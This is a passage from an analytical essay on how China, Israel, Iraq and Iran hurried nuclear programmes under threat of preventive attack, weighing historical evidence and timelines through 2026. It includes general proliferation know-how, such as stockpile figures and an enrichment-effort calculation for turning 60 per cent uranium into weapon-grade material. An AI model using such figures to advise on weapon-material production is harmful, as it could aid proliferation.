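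Some of the improvisation was dangerous. In 1960, workers making the explosive parts melted the explosives in a drum and finished the parts by hand because their melting furnace had not arrived. In March 1964, Liu Jie told a meeting that time was short and that those present should quickly choose a method for making the large explosive components. The history describes the chosen technique as an improvement and does not suggest that it made the bomb less safe.

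Other work went slowly. Staff at Lanzhou began trial processing in December 1961 but did not obtain usable highly enriched uranium until January 1964. In June 1964 scientists measured how close the bomb's uranium would come to an accidental chain reaction, with special safety inspectors on every shift. The same month they exploded a full-scale copy of the bomb without its nuclear material. The worker who would install the core practised several times. At the end of August the test team held a complete rehearsal, and in October the commanders on site chose the final date based on the weather.

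An official history is likely to dwell on precautions and leave out accidents, so the work was probably more dangerous than this account suggests. But Mao's decision in September can't have affected the safety of the design much, because the bomb was already complete and he brought forward only the test. He gave up the chance to test it together with an air-dropped bomb, which would have shown at once that China could use the weapon in war.

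### How much of the timing the threat explains

Fear of a preventive attack could explain why China tested in October rather than the following spring, about six months later, and why it refused to wait longer for the inland bases. It cannot explain most of the schedule, which dates from 1962, or why China had to improvise after it lost Soviet help.

Diplomacy also affected the exact date. Zhou says in *Zhou Enlai's Speech at the War-Planning Meeting of the Central Military Commission* (1965) that the leaders chose a time after a conference of non-aligned countries, where India had asked China not to test. Fravel adds that they moved the test from early to mid-October so that it would not happen while foreign dignitaries were visiting for China's national day. The leaders probably would not have delayed the test for this reason if they had expected an attack any day.

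American threats help explain why China first wanted a bomb. Mao approved the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), the Chinese government's statement on the day of the test, said that American nuclear threats had forced China to build the weapon. The statement was propaganda, but it fits Mao's decision nine years earlier. A general fear of the United States is easy to confuse with a fear of losing the nuclear plants in an attack, because both favour getting a bomb quickly, but only the second gives a government a reason to finish before a particular attack.

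### A bomb without a reliable means of delivery

Johnson had rejected an unprovoked attack a month before the test, so the test did not cause American restraint. American officials continued to consider attacks after it. On 2 November the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. A presidential committee on the spread of nuclear weapons considered using force against the sites but did not recommend it. In the spring of 1965, navy officials proposed sinking a Chinese missile submarine on its first voyage.

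Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded an attack before China could deliver its weapons. There was a serious argument for attacking soon after the test. China had exploded a device on a tower, but until it had aircraft or missiles that could get through, an attacker would risk little nuclear retaliation. A first test can therefore increase the danger of attack for a time, even if the finished arsenal later reduces it.

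Soon after the first test, Zhou passed on a plan to drop a bomb from an aircraft in 1965, fire a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and test a hydrogen bomb in 1967. China met all three dates. The air-dropped test came seven months after the first explosion and the missile test came two years after. Each showed that a delivery method could work, but did not give China a force that could survive an attack and hit back. The 1966 missile had a range of little more than 1,000 kilometres, so it could not reach Moscow or the American mainland from China. Burr and Richelson note that China did not test-fire a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

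Even a low monthly risk of attack adds up over two years. At 2 per cent a month, the chance of an attack between the first explosion and the missile test would have been about 38 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but a government that treated a successful test as the end of the danger could badly underestimate the risk it still faced.

China's leaders do not seem to have made that mistake. In his May 1965 speech, Zhou still discussed how China would endure an American nuclear attack, and said that the better China prepared, the more inclined the enemy would be to retreat. Later Chinese policy put great weight on the survival of its nuclear forces. Fravel describes how China based most of them in tunnels and silos, and afterwards sought mobile missiles and submarines.

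The programme also took some of its clearest risks after the first test. In October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over Chinese territory, where a failure in flight could have been disastrous. Engineers also designed and manufactured parts of the first hydrogen device at the same time to save months. They exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year before the target they had set in 1965.

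Another danger that autumn came from political disorder at home during the Cultural Revolution. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* recounts that officials feared the Red Guards, militant young supporters of Mao, would seize the train carrying the warheads to the test site. The officials mainly worried that a seizure would delay the test indefinitely. A slower programme might have faced this risk for longer.

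### The Soviet threat of 1969

The Soviet Union, which had refused to help Kennedy attack China's nuclear sites, made the most explicit threat against them almost five years after China's first test. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and the clashes continued into the summer. Burr and Richelson write that Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear capability in August, but they leave open whether it meant to carry this out. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked the Chinese sites. The question could have been genuine, or it could have been meant to frighten Beijing, since the Americans were likely to pass it on.

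China already had atomic and hydrogen bombs, so an attack could no longer have kept it from becoming a nuclear power. But an attack could still have stopped it from building a force able to threaten Moscow. The 1964 test had not ruled out an attack.

The Soviet Union did not attack, and China's weapons may be part of the reason. A few surviving bombs could have destroyed cities in the Soviet Far East. But Soviet leaders also had to consider a long war with a huge country, and they could not be sure how the United States would respond. Burr and Richelson cite one author who argues that President Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike. China also partly gave way by agreeing to new border talks, which opened in Beijing on 20 October. Shortly before the Soviet delegation arrived, almost exactly five years after the first test, many of China's senior leaders left Beijing,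 fearing a surprise attack.

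## Israel in 1967 and Iraq in 1990: weapons hurried as war approached

China's engineers worked to a two-year schedule, but Israel in May 1967 and Iraq in August 1990 expected war within weeks or months. In each country, officials tried to turn an unfinished nuclear programme into one usable device. Israel seems to have got a crude one ready in time but never used it. Iraq had not extracted any uranium for its bomb when American-led forces began bombing in January 1991.

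Israeli and Iraqi officials wanted a nuclear weapon in case the war went badly. Their aim differed from finishing a project before a rival can destroy it, and neither war was mainly about the nuclear programme. But time was similarly short, and the cases show what people leave out when they have to hurry.

### The threat to Dimona

Israel's programme centred on a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned in 1960 and again in 1966 that Egypt would go to war to stop Israel from getting nuclear weapons, but these threats do not seem to have made Israel hurry. Yitzhak Yaakov, the colonel who ran the Israeli army's weapons development, recalled that the project was not a crash effort before 1967 (Cohen, 1999, *Interview with Yitzhak 'Ya’tza' Ya’akov by Avner Cohen*). His department discussed nuclear weapons in plans covering five to ten years, and he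 thought the dates in such plans were meaningless because the errors were always so large. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that Levi Eshkol, prime minister from 1963, refused to allow a nuclear test and doubted that other countries would ever let Israel use the bomb.

The danger looked much closer in mid-May 1967, when Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert, next to Israel. Egyptian MiG-21 fighters flew over the Dimona area on 17 and 26 May. The pilots may only have been taking photographs, but an air force would also need photographs to plan an attack on the reactor. Avner Cohen, the historian who interviewed Yaakov, has since written about Israeli fears of an air attack on Dimona, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New Research Examines the Nuclear Dimensions of the 1967 Middle East War* (2019).

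In The Jerusalem Post's *Was the Six Day War fought in part over Israel’s nuclear program?*, Cohen says that Egypt came very close to launching an offensive on 27 May. He suggests, as a possible alternative to the usual account, that the nuclear programme helped bring about the war. Most Israelis feared for the whole country rather than the reactor. Yaakov remembered everyone thinking that Israel was finished, though he admitted to exaggerating a little.

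### An improvised device

Before the crisis, Israeli engineers had been building a nuclear device for experiments. Yaakov said they had no fuse for a bomb and had done no work on carrying one by aircraft, because they did not think they had reached that stage. In May, people in the programme realised they could assemble the experimental device and use it as it was. Yaakov called this spontaneous and said he would not be surprised if ten groups had thought of it at once. Weapons developers usually have little to do once a war is close, and these engineers were looking for a way to help.

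The device, which the team called the "spider", and its nuclear core were in separate places. Yaakov knew of one core, but another participant remembered two. Yaakov worried most about the detonators. In an implosion bomb, explosives around the core have to go off at almost exactly the same moment to squeeze it evenly. He had read that problems with this timing delayed the first American test, and Israel had never tested a device.

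Yaakov and his superior, Rehavam Ze'evi, planned to explode the device on a mountain near Abu Ageila in Sinai, where Egypt had many troops. Helicopters would carry it there with a small team from Sayeret Matkal, an elite commando unit. While paratroopers staged a diversion nearby, the team would spend the night assembling the device and then wait for orders from both the prime minister and the chief of staff. The team would be about 1.5 kilometres from the explosion. Yaakov remembered wondering whether he would burn at once or be thrown into the air.

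The plan, code-named Samson, was to be used only if Egyptian forces broke into Israel or fired missiles at it. Yaakov recalled some talk of a line near the coastal city of Ashdod, but the order left the decision to the prime minister. The aim was to shock Egypt into stopping or the great powers into intervening, rather than to kill as many Egyptians as possible.

The planners prepared all this quickly. Yaakov thought it took about half a day to write the order and get it signed. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, had collapsed from strain on 23 May, and Cohen estimates that Rabin signed the order a day or two later. Rabin said little, and Yaakov was not sure he was concentrating. Yaakov did not know whether Eshkol had approved. Cohen points out that the civilian bodies in charge of the nuclear parts did not take orders from Rabin, so a politician should have agreed first. Yaakov replied that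 in those days people would simply have cooperated.

Besides skipping the nuclear test, the team never rehearsed the operation or practised landing at a similar site. Yaakov and the commandos' leader flew out to look at the mountain but turned back early, apparently because of a warning that Egyptian aircraft were taking off. Yaakov remembered officials practising how to pass on a nuclear order by telephone, but he thought that exercise took place after the war. If Egyptian forces had shot down the helicopter carrying the core, they would have had a good chance of capturing Israel's nuclear material.

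On 5 June Israel attacked first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force. Yaakov waited in his Tel Aviv office for Egyptian missiles that never came, and by the second day people around him were celebrating. He did not recall anyone ordering the team to stand down.

### How good the evidence is

The details of the plan come mostly from Yaakov's memory. He had kept a copy of the order in a safe at home, but the authorities took it away, so by 1999 he was recalling a paper he had written 32 years earlier. Some of his dates shifted as he talked. In the Hebrew transcript he first says he flew back from a visit to California on about 29 May, a week before the war, and then moves his return to the middle of the month. He is a direct witness to the military plan, but he says he took no part in building the device, so his account of the engineers' work is much weaker evidence.

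Cohen's own descriptions of the device vary. The Arms Control Association's *The Untold Nuclear Dimension of the Six-Day War* (2007), a press release about one of his articles, refers to "complete nuclear weapons". The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* (2017) refers to Israel's first rudimentary devices. In the Jerusalem Post interview, Cohen says that people worked day and night but that Israel only "almost had something". A set of parts that a team could assemble overnight on a hilltop would fit the last two descriptions fairly well, but hardly the first.

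A second witness, Elie Geisler, supports part of the story. Geisler, who had trained as a radiation-safety officer at Dimona, told Cohen that in late May 1967 the head of the nuclear project gave him a radioactive "package" to guard. His account makes it more likely that Israel had prepared nuclear material for use, but it is little evidence of whether anyone meant to take it to Sinai. The Times of Israel's *'I'd stand in this small room, stare at the object with awe'* notes that not all scholars accept Cohen's view.

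Michael Oren, a historian of the war who later became a government minister, rejected the story in JTA's *Six-Day War expert Michael Oren rejects NYT report of nuclear doomsday plan* (2017). He said that thousands of declassified documents gave it no support, and that relying on a single source was bad practice. The lack of documents is limited evidence against the story, because Israel would be unlikely to declassify papers about such a plan. His objection to the single source is fair. Yaakov also told the story to the journalist Ronen Bergman, according to Ynet's *Israel planned to detonate nuclear device in Sinai during Six-Day War*, but he is still the only witness. The Jerusalem Post's *Flouting the nuclear taboo* says that some officials did consider the idea, but that it lasted about 24 hours and never became feasible.

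Israel probably prepared a device in a hurry. The Sinai plan seems to have existed on paper, but it is much less certain how close anyone came to carrying it out.

### A weapon nobody knew about

Egypt suspected that Israel wanted a bomb, but there is no sign that it knew of the work in May. Israel had good reason to keep quiet, because Nasser had threatened war over an Israeli bomb and an announcement might have provoked the attack Israel feared. But a secret device could not deter Egypt from attacking, so it could not work as a fait accompli.

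The Samson plan dealt with this by using the explosion itself to reveal that Israel had a nuclear weapon. The explosion would have come too late to protect Dimona, since Egypt would already have invaded or fired its missiles. It would also have used up the device. If Yaakov was right that there was only one core, Israel would have had no nuclear weapon left, although Egypt and the Soviet Union could not have known that. If the device had failed, Israel would have been losing a war with its last resort already used.

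In a draft of a novel, Yaakov had Israeli officials let a suspected American informant learn about the device, so that the Americans would tell the Soviet Union, which would then restrain Egypt. There is no evidence that anyone tried this in 1967. A leak would have been much less dangerous than an explosion, but it would not have proved to Egypt that the device worked.

Even when Israel was clearly winning, Yaakov wrote a three-page proposal to explode a device above ground to show Arab states that they could not conquer Israel. He remembered no response. Israel's leaders thus seem to have had a chance to reveal their new capability but not taken it. The air attack of 5 June removed the danger to Dimona, and a state with such strong conventional forces had less need of a finished bomb.

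### Iraq's order of August 1990

Iraq was much further from a weapon. According to Albright (1997), *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, it formally decided to build one in 1988 and planned to have the first in the summer of 1991. Iraq had expanded its secret enrichment work after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, but by August 1990 its main enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule. Albright thinks the plant could not have met its first target, 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, before 1992.

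Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United Nations imposed a trade embargo four days later, and the United States began sending troops to the region. In mid-August the Iraqi leadership ordered a crash programme to build one nuclear weapon within six months.

The shortcut was to use uranium that Iraq already had. France and the Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with research reactor fuel containing nearly 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (1997), a report to the United Nations Security Council. The French fuel was about 93 per cent enriched, and most of the highly enriched Soviet fuel about 80 per cent. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear material, regularly checked that none of this uranium was missing. Taking it for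 a bomb would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had joined.

Iraq could not have used all of the fuel. Some of it had already been in a reactor, which made it radioactive and harder to process. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* cites an IAEA estimate that the crash programme could have extracted around 25 kilograms of uranium, enough for one low-yield device by the end of 1991. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a plan to build one or two weapons, but 25 kilograms would probably not have been enough for two, since Albright estimates that each would have needed about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

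### How far the work had got

The crash programme had several steps, and Iraq had completed none of them when the bombing began.

| Step | State of work in January 1991 |
|---|---|
| Extract the uranium from the fuel | Ready to begin, but all the fuel was still intact |
| Enrich part of it further | Single centrifuges tested, but no working group of them |
| Turn it into metal | Small pieces of natural uranium cast by crude methods |
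| Build the explosive package | Well advanced, but unfinished |

The extraction would have been far more ambitious than anything Iraqi chemists had done. They had processed irradiated reactor material three times, recovering about five grams of plutonium in all, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. But the IAEA judged that they could have begun recovering the enriched uranium by January.

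Inspections may have held Iraq back. The IAEA checked the reactor fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990, three months after the order, and missing fuel would have exposed the plan. After the inspectors left, Iraq probably had some months before they returned.

The equipment to enrich the uranium further looked less likely to be ready. A longer copy of Albright's report, on exportcontrols.info, describes two test stands, each running a single centrifuge, which engineers took apart and hid at the end of 1990. They had not finished the building for a group of 120 centrifuges. In September 1990 Iraq tried to import a machine for making centrifuge parts through Singapore, but the embargo stopped it in Jordan. Khidhir Hamza, a former senior official in the programme, told Albright that the weapon designers were considering using the uranium without enriching it further. That would have saved time, but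 a bomb needs more uranium if it is less enriched, and Iraq had little to spare.

The embargo delayed the metalwork too. Iraqi engineers had cast a sphere of natural uranium five centimetres across and some hemispheres of the same size. They expected much better results from new equipment, but a lot of it never arrived. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made the bomb urgent but also cut off the supplies needed to build it. The Washington Institute thinks that without the invasion, Iraq's slower programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

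The six-month timetable would have been too slow even if everything had gone well, because it ran to about mid-February 1991 and the bombing started in mid-January. Albright writes that the work was several months behind by January, and that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of the year. The IAEA found no document that confirms how far the weapon design had got.

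### What one Iraqi bomb could have done

Iraq's design was too big for its missiles. It was about 120 centimetres across, whereas the Al Hussein missile needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres. Iraq was developing a larger missile that could have carried it, but did not expect to finish it until 1993. Iraqi forces might have tried to take the device by truck into the path of an invading army or to a city within reach. An aircraft carrying it would have had to evade an enemy that controlled the sky.

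Nobody could have been sure that the device would explode. Iraq planned to gain confidence in its designs through experiments short of a nuclear test. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the weapons programme in the 1980s, told inspectors that Iraq would not have held a test until it had a few weapons. Testing its only weapon would have shown that Iraq could build a bomb but left it without one.

If Iraq had finished the device and told nobody, the coalition would have carried on as before. An announcement might have seemed like a bluff, but foreign governments could not easily have dismissed it if IAEA inspectors had returned to find 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium missing. Those governments might have become more reluctant to send troops into Iraq, or more determined to find the bomb before Iraq could use it.

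### What the attackers knew

American intelligence had noticed the danger in general terms. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an American estimate, made at the time, that Iraq could build a device in six months to a year if it had highly enriched uranium, though the device would be too big for a missile. Iraq's own target was also six months.

But the coalition does not seem to have known that Iraq had ordered a crash programme. NTI says the bombing "unknowingly" hampered the programme. After the war, the IAEA feared that Iraq had moved and hidden the reactor fuel, so inspectors made finding it an early priority. Iraq revealed the crash programme only after General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, five years after the order.

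The coalition could stop the plan without knowing about it. Its aircraft attacked Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and destroyed the laboratory for processing used fuel. They also badly damaged the building where Iraq was constructing a larger plant for uranium metal. The enriched uranium survived, and the IAEA had removed all of it by February 1994. Albright writes that Iraq is believed to have continued parts of the crash programme after the war, until inspections began in May 1991.

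### Assembling parts and making them

Neither country had tested its design, but Israel already had a core and most of a device, whereas Iraq still had to make a core. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps in the table had a 75 per cent chance of being finished on time, independently of the others. A project with all four steps left would finish on time only about one time in three, while a project with just the last step left would do so three times in four. This is why ordering people to hurry helps much more near the end of a project than in the middle.

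Israel's final rush could be short because it followed years of unhurried work, done partly under Nasser's threats. A state in that position can hold back from the final step until it thinks war is close. A rival that watches only for a crash programme may then see nothing until a few days are left.

The two projects also differed in how easily an enemy could stop them. Israel could keep a core and a device in separate hiding places, and an attack on Dimona would not have destroyed parts already moved elsewhere. Iraq needed working laboratories, and its most important ones were at a site that foreign governments had known about for years.

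## Iran: near the threshold and attacked

Iran worked on uranium enrichment for decades, much of the time under IAEA inspection, whereas Iraq's crash programme lasted months. Iran reached the point where it could make the material for a bomb within days, but no one has shown that it decided to build one. Israel and the United States sabotaged the programme for years, bombed it in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Iran insists that its work is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Associated Press, 2025).

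### The zone of immunity

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, began to warn that in about nine months Iran would enter a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear programme would be too well protected for Israel to stop. He told CNN this was because Iran was duplicating parts of the programme, spreading it over more sites and hiding some of it, according to the Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*. Barak did not believe Iran had decided to build a weapon. In remarks quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not given the order and wanted to reach the zone first. If Barak was right, Iran planned to protect its programme before any attempt to build a bomb.

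Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, made the warning believable. Iran had been building it in secret until President Obama revealed it in September 2009. Katz writes in *Barak* that the plant is close to 100 metres underground and that Barak believed a conventional attack could not destroy it. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to produce uranium for a weapon.

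But Fordow was safe only from Israel, because the United States had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them. Its defence secretary, Leon Panetta, told Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye" while America could "deliver the knockout punch", according to *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a study of the two governments' quarrel over Iran. Israel was therefore running out of time to act alone, while the United States could wait. Israel also wanted to stop Iran from being able to produce a bomb quickly at protected sites, whereas Obama's limit was actually producing one. Israel thus had reason to attack sooner than the United States, and a state with several possible attackers has to worry about the most impatient one.

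The prospect of immunity put pressure on Israel to attack early. RUSI's *What is the zone of immunity?* describes Iran's entry into the zone as a red line expected to trigger an Israeli strike. In his account, published by Tablet, Barak says that Israel needed a compelling urgency before it could attack, and that the approaching zone of immunity would provide it. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) reports that he described three plans to strike between 2010 and 2012, which fell through for different reasons.

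Hardening can provoke an attack if it is slow and visible. In the worked model, for a state facing a 5 per cent monthly attack rate, a pause of up to about 13 months is worthwhile if it reduces the rate to 1 per cent. If construction raises the rate to 10 per cent while it lasts, the longest worthwhile pause falls to about six months.

Israel's urgency may have been partly for show. *Restraining an Ally* argues that Israel created a war scare to obtain a firm American promise to stop Iran, by force if necessary. But it also reports Barak's recollection that one of Prime Minister Netanyahu's confidants asked him about striking two weeks before the American election of 2012. Israel's leaders could have meant the threat and also wanted Washington to hear it. Israel did not attack then, and Iran did not rush to build a bomb during Barak's nine months.

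### Sabotage and Iran's answers

The best-known act of sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in June 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It infected the controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. It occasionally made the machines spin too fast or too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Around the start of 2010, Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing.

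Iran first enriched uranium to 20 per cent in February 2010 because it wanted fuel for a research reactor and talks on buying some had stalled. This was probably not a response to Stuxnet, which Iran does not seem to have known about yet.

Between January 2010 and January 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists. A fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived a car bomb and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. In June 2011 he announced that Iran would move its 20 per cent enrichment to Fordow and triple the output. The killings may have made Iran's leaders keener to use Fordow, but they cannot explain why Iran built it, because Iran had chosen the site years before.

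The 2015 nuclear agreement interrupted this pattern. The killings of scientists had stopped by then. Iran accepted limits on the amount and enrichment of its uranium, stopped enriching at Fordow and allowed closer inspections, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was keeping to it. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them step by step.

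Sabotage resumed in 2020, and this time Iran's answers followed much more closely:

| Attack | What Iran did next |
|---|---|
| July 2020: explosion at a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Announced a replacement inside a nearby mountain |
| November 2020: killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, former head of the weapons programme | Passed a law within days requiring 20 per cent enrichment, which began in January 2021, and threatening to limit inspections |
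| April 2021: explosion at Natanz that cut the power and damaged centrifuges | Announced 60 per cent enrichment two days later and began it that week |
| June 2021: attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj | Put a cage against drones around a building at Isfahan |

The April 2021 explosion came five days after Iran and other governments opened talks in Vienna on reviving the nuclear agreement. President Hassan Rouhani presented 60 per cent enrichment as a reply to the sabotage. Iran could start producing the material easily because it needed only two cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. The sabotage reduced Iran's total capacity, but Iran moved closer to a weapon.

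Iran's protective measures were slower and less successful. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) identifies the caged building at Isfahan as a plausible target of Israel's bombing in 2025 and says it was still in ruins in January 2026. The cage was designed to stop a drone attack like the one at Karaj and could not protect the building from air strikes.

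### Sprint, bargaining or gradual expansion

The IAEA estimates how much uranium Iran has at each level of enrichment. About 42 kilograms at 60 per cent would be enough, with further enrichment, for one bomb. Its estimates for uranium enriched up to 60 per cent rose as follows:

| Date | Stockpile at up to 60 per cent | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 kg | 0.4 |
| October 2022 | 62 kg | 1.5 |
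| October 2023 | 128 kg | 3.1 |
| October 2024 | 182 kg | 4.3 |
| February 2025 | 275 kg | 6.5 |
| May 2025 | 409 kg | 9.7 |
| 13 June 2025 | 441 kg | 10.5 |

The IAEA reports quantities of enriched uranium but not how long a bomb would take, so estimates of time come from governments and private analysts. The Obama administration calculated that under the 2015 agreement Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. In February 2023 an American defence official put the time at about 12 days, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was probably less than a week. These figures don't include turning the uranium into a weapon, which America's most senior military officer said in 2023 would take Iran several more months.

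Until late 2024, Iran's behaviour looks more like bargaining combined with a steady expansion of its plants than a sprint for a bomb. A state sprinting for a bomb would hardly have stayed at 60 per cent enrichment for four years while inspectors measured its stock every few weeks. Iran announced many of its steps in public, and took several just after events it wanted to protest. Crisis Group records that Iran began 60 per cent enrichment at Fordow in reaction to an IAEA resolution of 17 November 2022 that criticised its lack of cooperation. Iran also slowed down around the end of 2023, when it diluted some of its 60 per cent uranium and the stockpile shrank slightly.

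Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by about 4 kilograms a month on average between April 2021 and October 2024, then by about 34 kilograms a month over the next seven and a half months. In December 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that a new arrangement of centrifuges at Fordow could increase output there four- to sixfold. The institute argued that Iran was building a capacity to make weapon-grade uranium under the guise of making 60 per cent material.

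This acceleration is the closest Iran came to a sprint. The country had just become much more vulnerable, because in the autumn of 2024 Israel had crippled Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences. A threatened government might well rush to produce material for a bomb. But Iran also faced new talks with Trump, in which a large stockpile would be useful, and the IAEA had just censured it again. Fear and bargaining explain the acceleration about equally well. American intelligence agencies still said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, so any sprint was for material, not a finished bomb.

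### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning.

Netanyahu said that Iran had begun turning its uranium into a weapon and could have one within months or perhaps a year. American intelligence did not support his claim of an active weapons effort, though Trump sided with Israel. Israel attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. It destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz where Iran made much of its 60 per cent uranium, and killed more than ten nuclear scientists, but it could not destroy Fordow. On 22 June American bombers dropped twelve of their largest conventional bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and missiles hit Isfahan. Panetta's remark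 to Barak proved a fair forecast. Fordow had given Iran some protection against Israel for more than thirteen years, until the United States joined the attack.

Assessments of the damage differed widely at first. Trump said the sites were obliterated. A preliminary American intelligence report put the setback to the programme at only months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The damage to the centrifuges was clearly severe. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports a finding that the three damaged plants had "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, and judges that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived.

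Nobody outside Iran knows where all of the uranium is. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) confirms that Iran had stored some in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance and asked to inspect the site, but Iran refused. The vehicles could have been there to guard the uranium, clear rubble or take the uranium away.

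The missing uranium matters because enriching it to 90 per cent would need only a small plant. Making 25 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from about 44 kilograms at 60 per cent takes roughly 56 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. If an advanced centrifuge provides five units a year, a single cascade of 174 could do this in a little over three weeks. Bombing three large plants does not rule this out, though Iran would need a secret workshop and enough working centrifuges, and would still have to build the weapon.

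### War again in 2026

Iran signed a new inspection agreement with the IAEA in Cairo in September 2025 and ended it in November, after the agency's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. On 2 February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. American and Iranian negotiators nevertheless held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with the head of the IAEA present.

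Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and his officials had given different justifications for the war, including setting back a nuclear weapons programme and pre-empting an Iranian missile attack. Iran retaliated across the region, including by striking Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

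The 2026 war seems to have done little further damage to Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA saw damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. A structure about 350 metres from Iran's working power reactor at Bushehr was also hit. Shafaq News, citing Reuters, reports that the IAEA's assessment of the programme had hardly changed after three months of war. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June but to none of the other declared sites.

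On 17 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. In it, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. By late July, Iran had gathered centrifuges at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground complex near Natanz, according to a report described in Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Some American officials thought Iran was trying to put the centrifuges where American bombs could not reach them. The Institute for Science and International Security had already identified the mountain as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme.

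Ynet's article also relays the clearest public evidence about Iran's intentions. American intelligence agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father was. ArcaMax reports that the agencies had long believed Ali Khamenei wanted to stay at the threshold of a weapon without the costs and risks of building one. But officials cautioned that much of the intelligence about the son dates from before the war. An Israeli strike wounded him on 28 February, and he had still not appeared or spoken in public by late July.

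Even if the assessment is right, it does not show Iran rushing to build a bomb. Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly sees little value in a crude device that Iran could not easily put on a missile, and wants a warhead for long-range missiles, which would take longer to develop. A leader whose main aim was to have a bomb before the next attack would probably choose the crude device, as Iraq did in 1990.

In November 2026 Iran still would not discuss renewed inspections, citing Trump's threats to attack its nuclear sites (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attack. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its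 report says*, 2026). A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany again demanded access (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

Iranian politicians were meanwhile arguing about whether to change their nuclear doctrine and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026) describes a withdrawal bill that a member of parliament introduced that spring. In late November the chair of parliament's national security committee said it was ready to pass such a law quickly once the leadership decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Analysts in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) suggest that Iran may gain more leverage by threatening to leave than by leaving. The treaty also requires three months' notice, which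 a state planning a secret dash for a bomb would be unlikely to give. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) suggests that the American midterm elections have made another full-scale attack less likely for now.

Outsiders know much less about Iran's programme than they did before the attacks, but none of this shows that Iran has decided to build a weapon.

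### Did Iran stop too soon or come too close?

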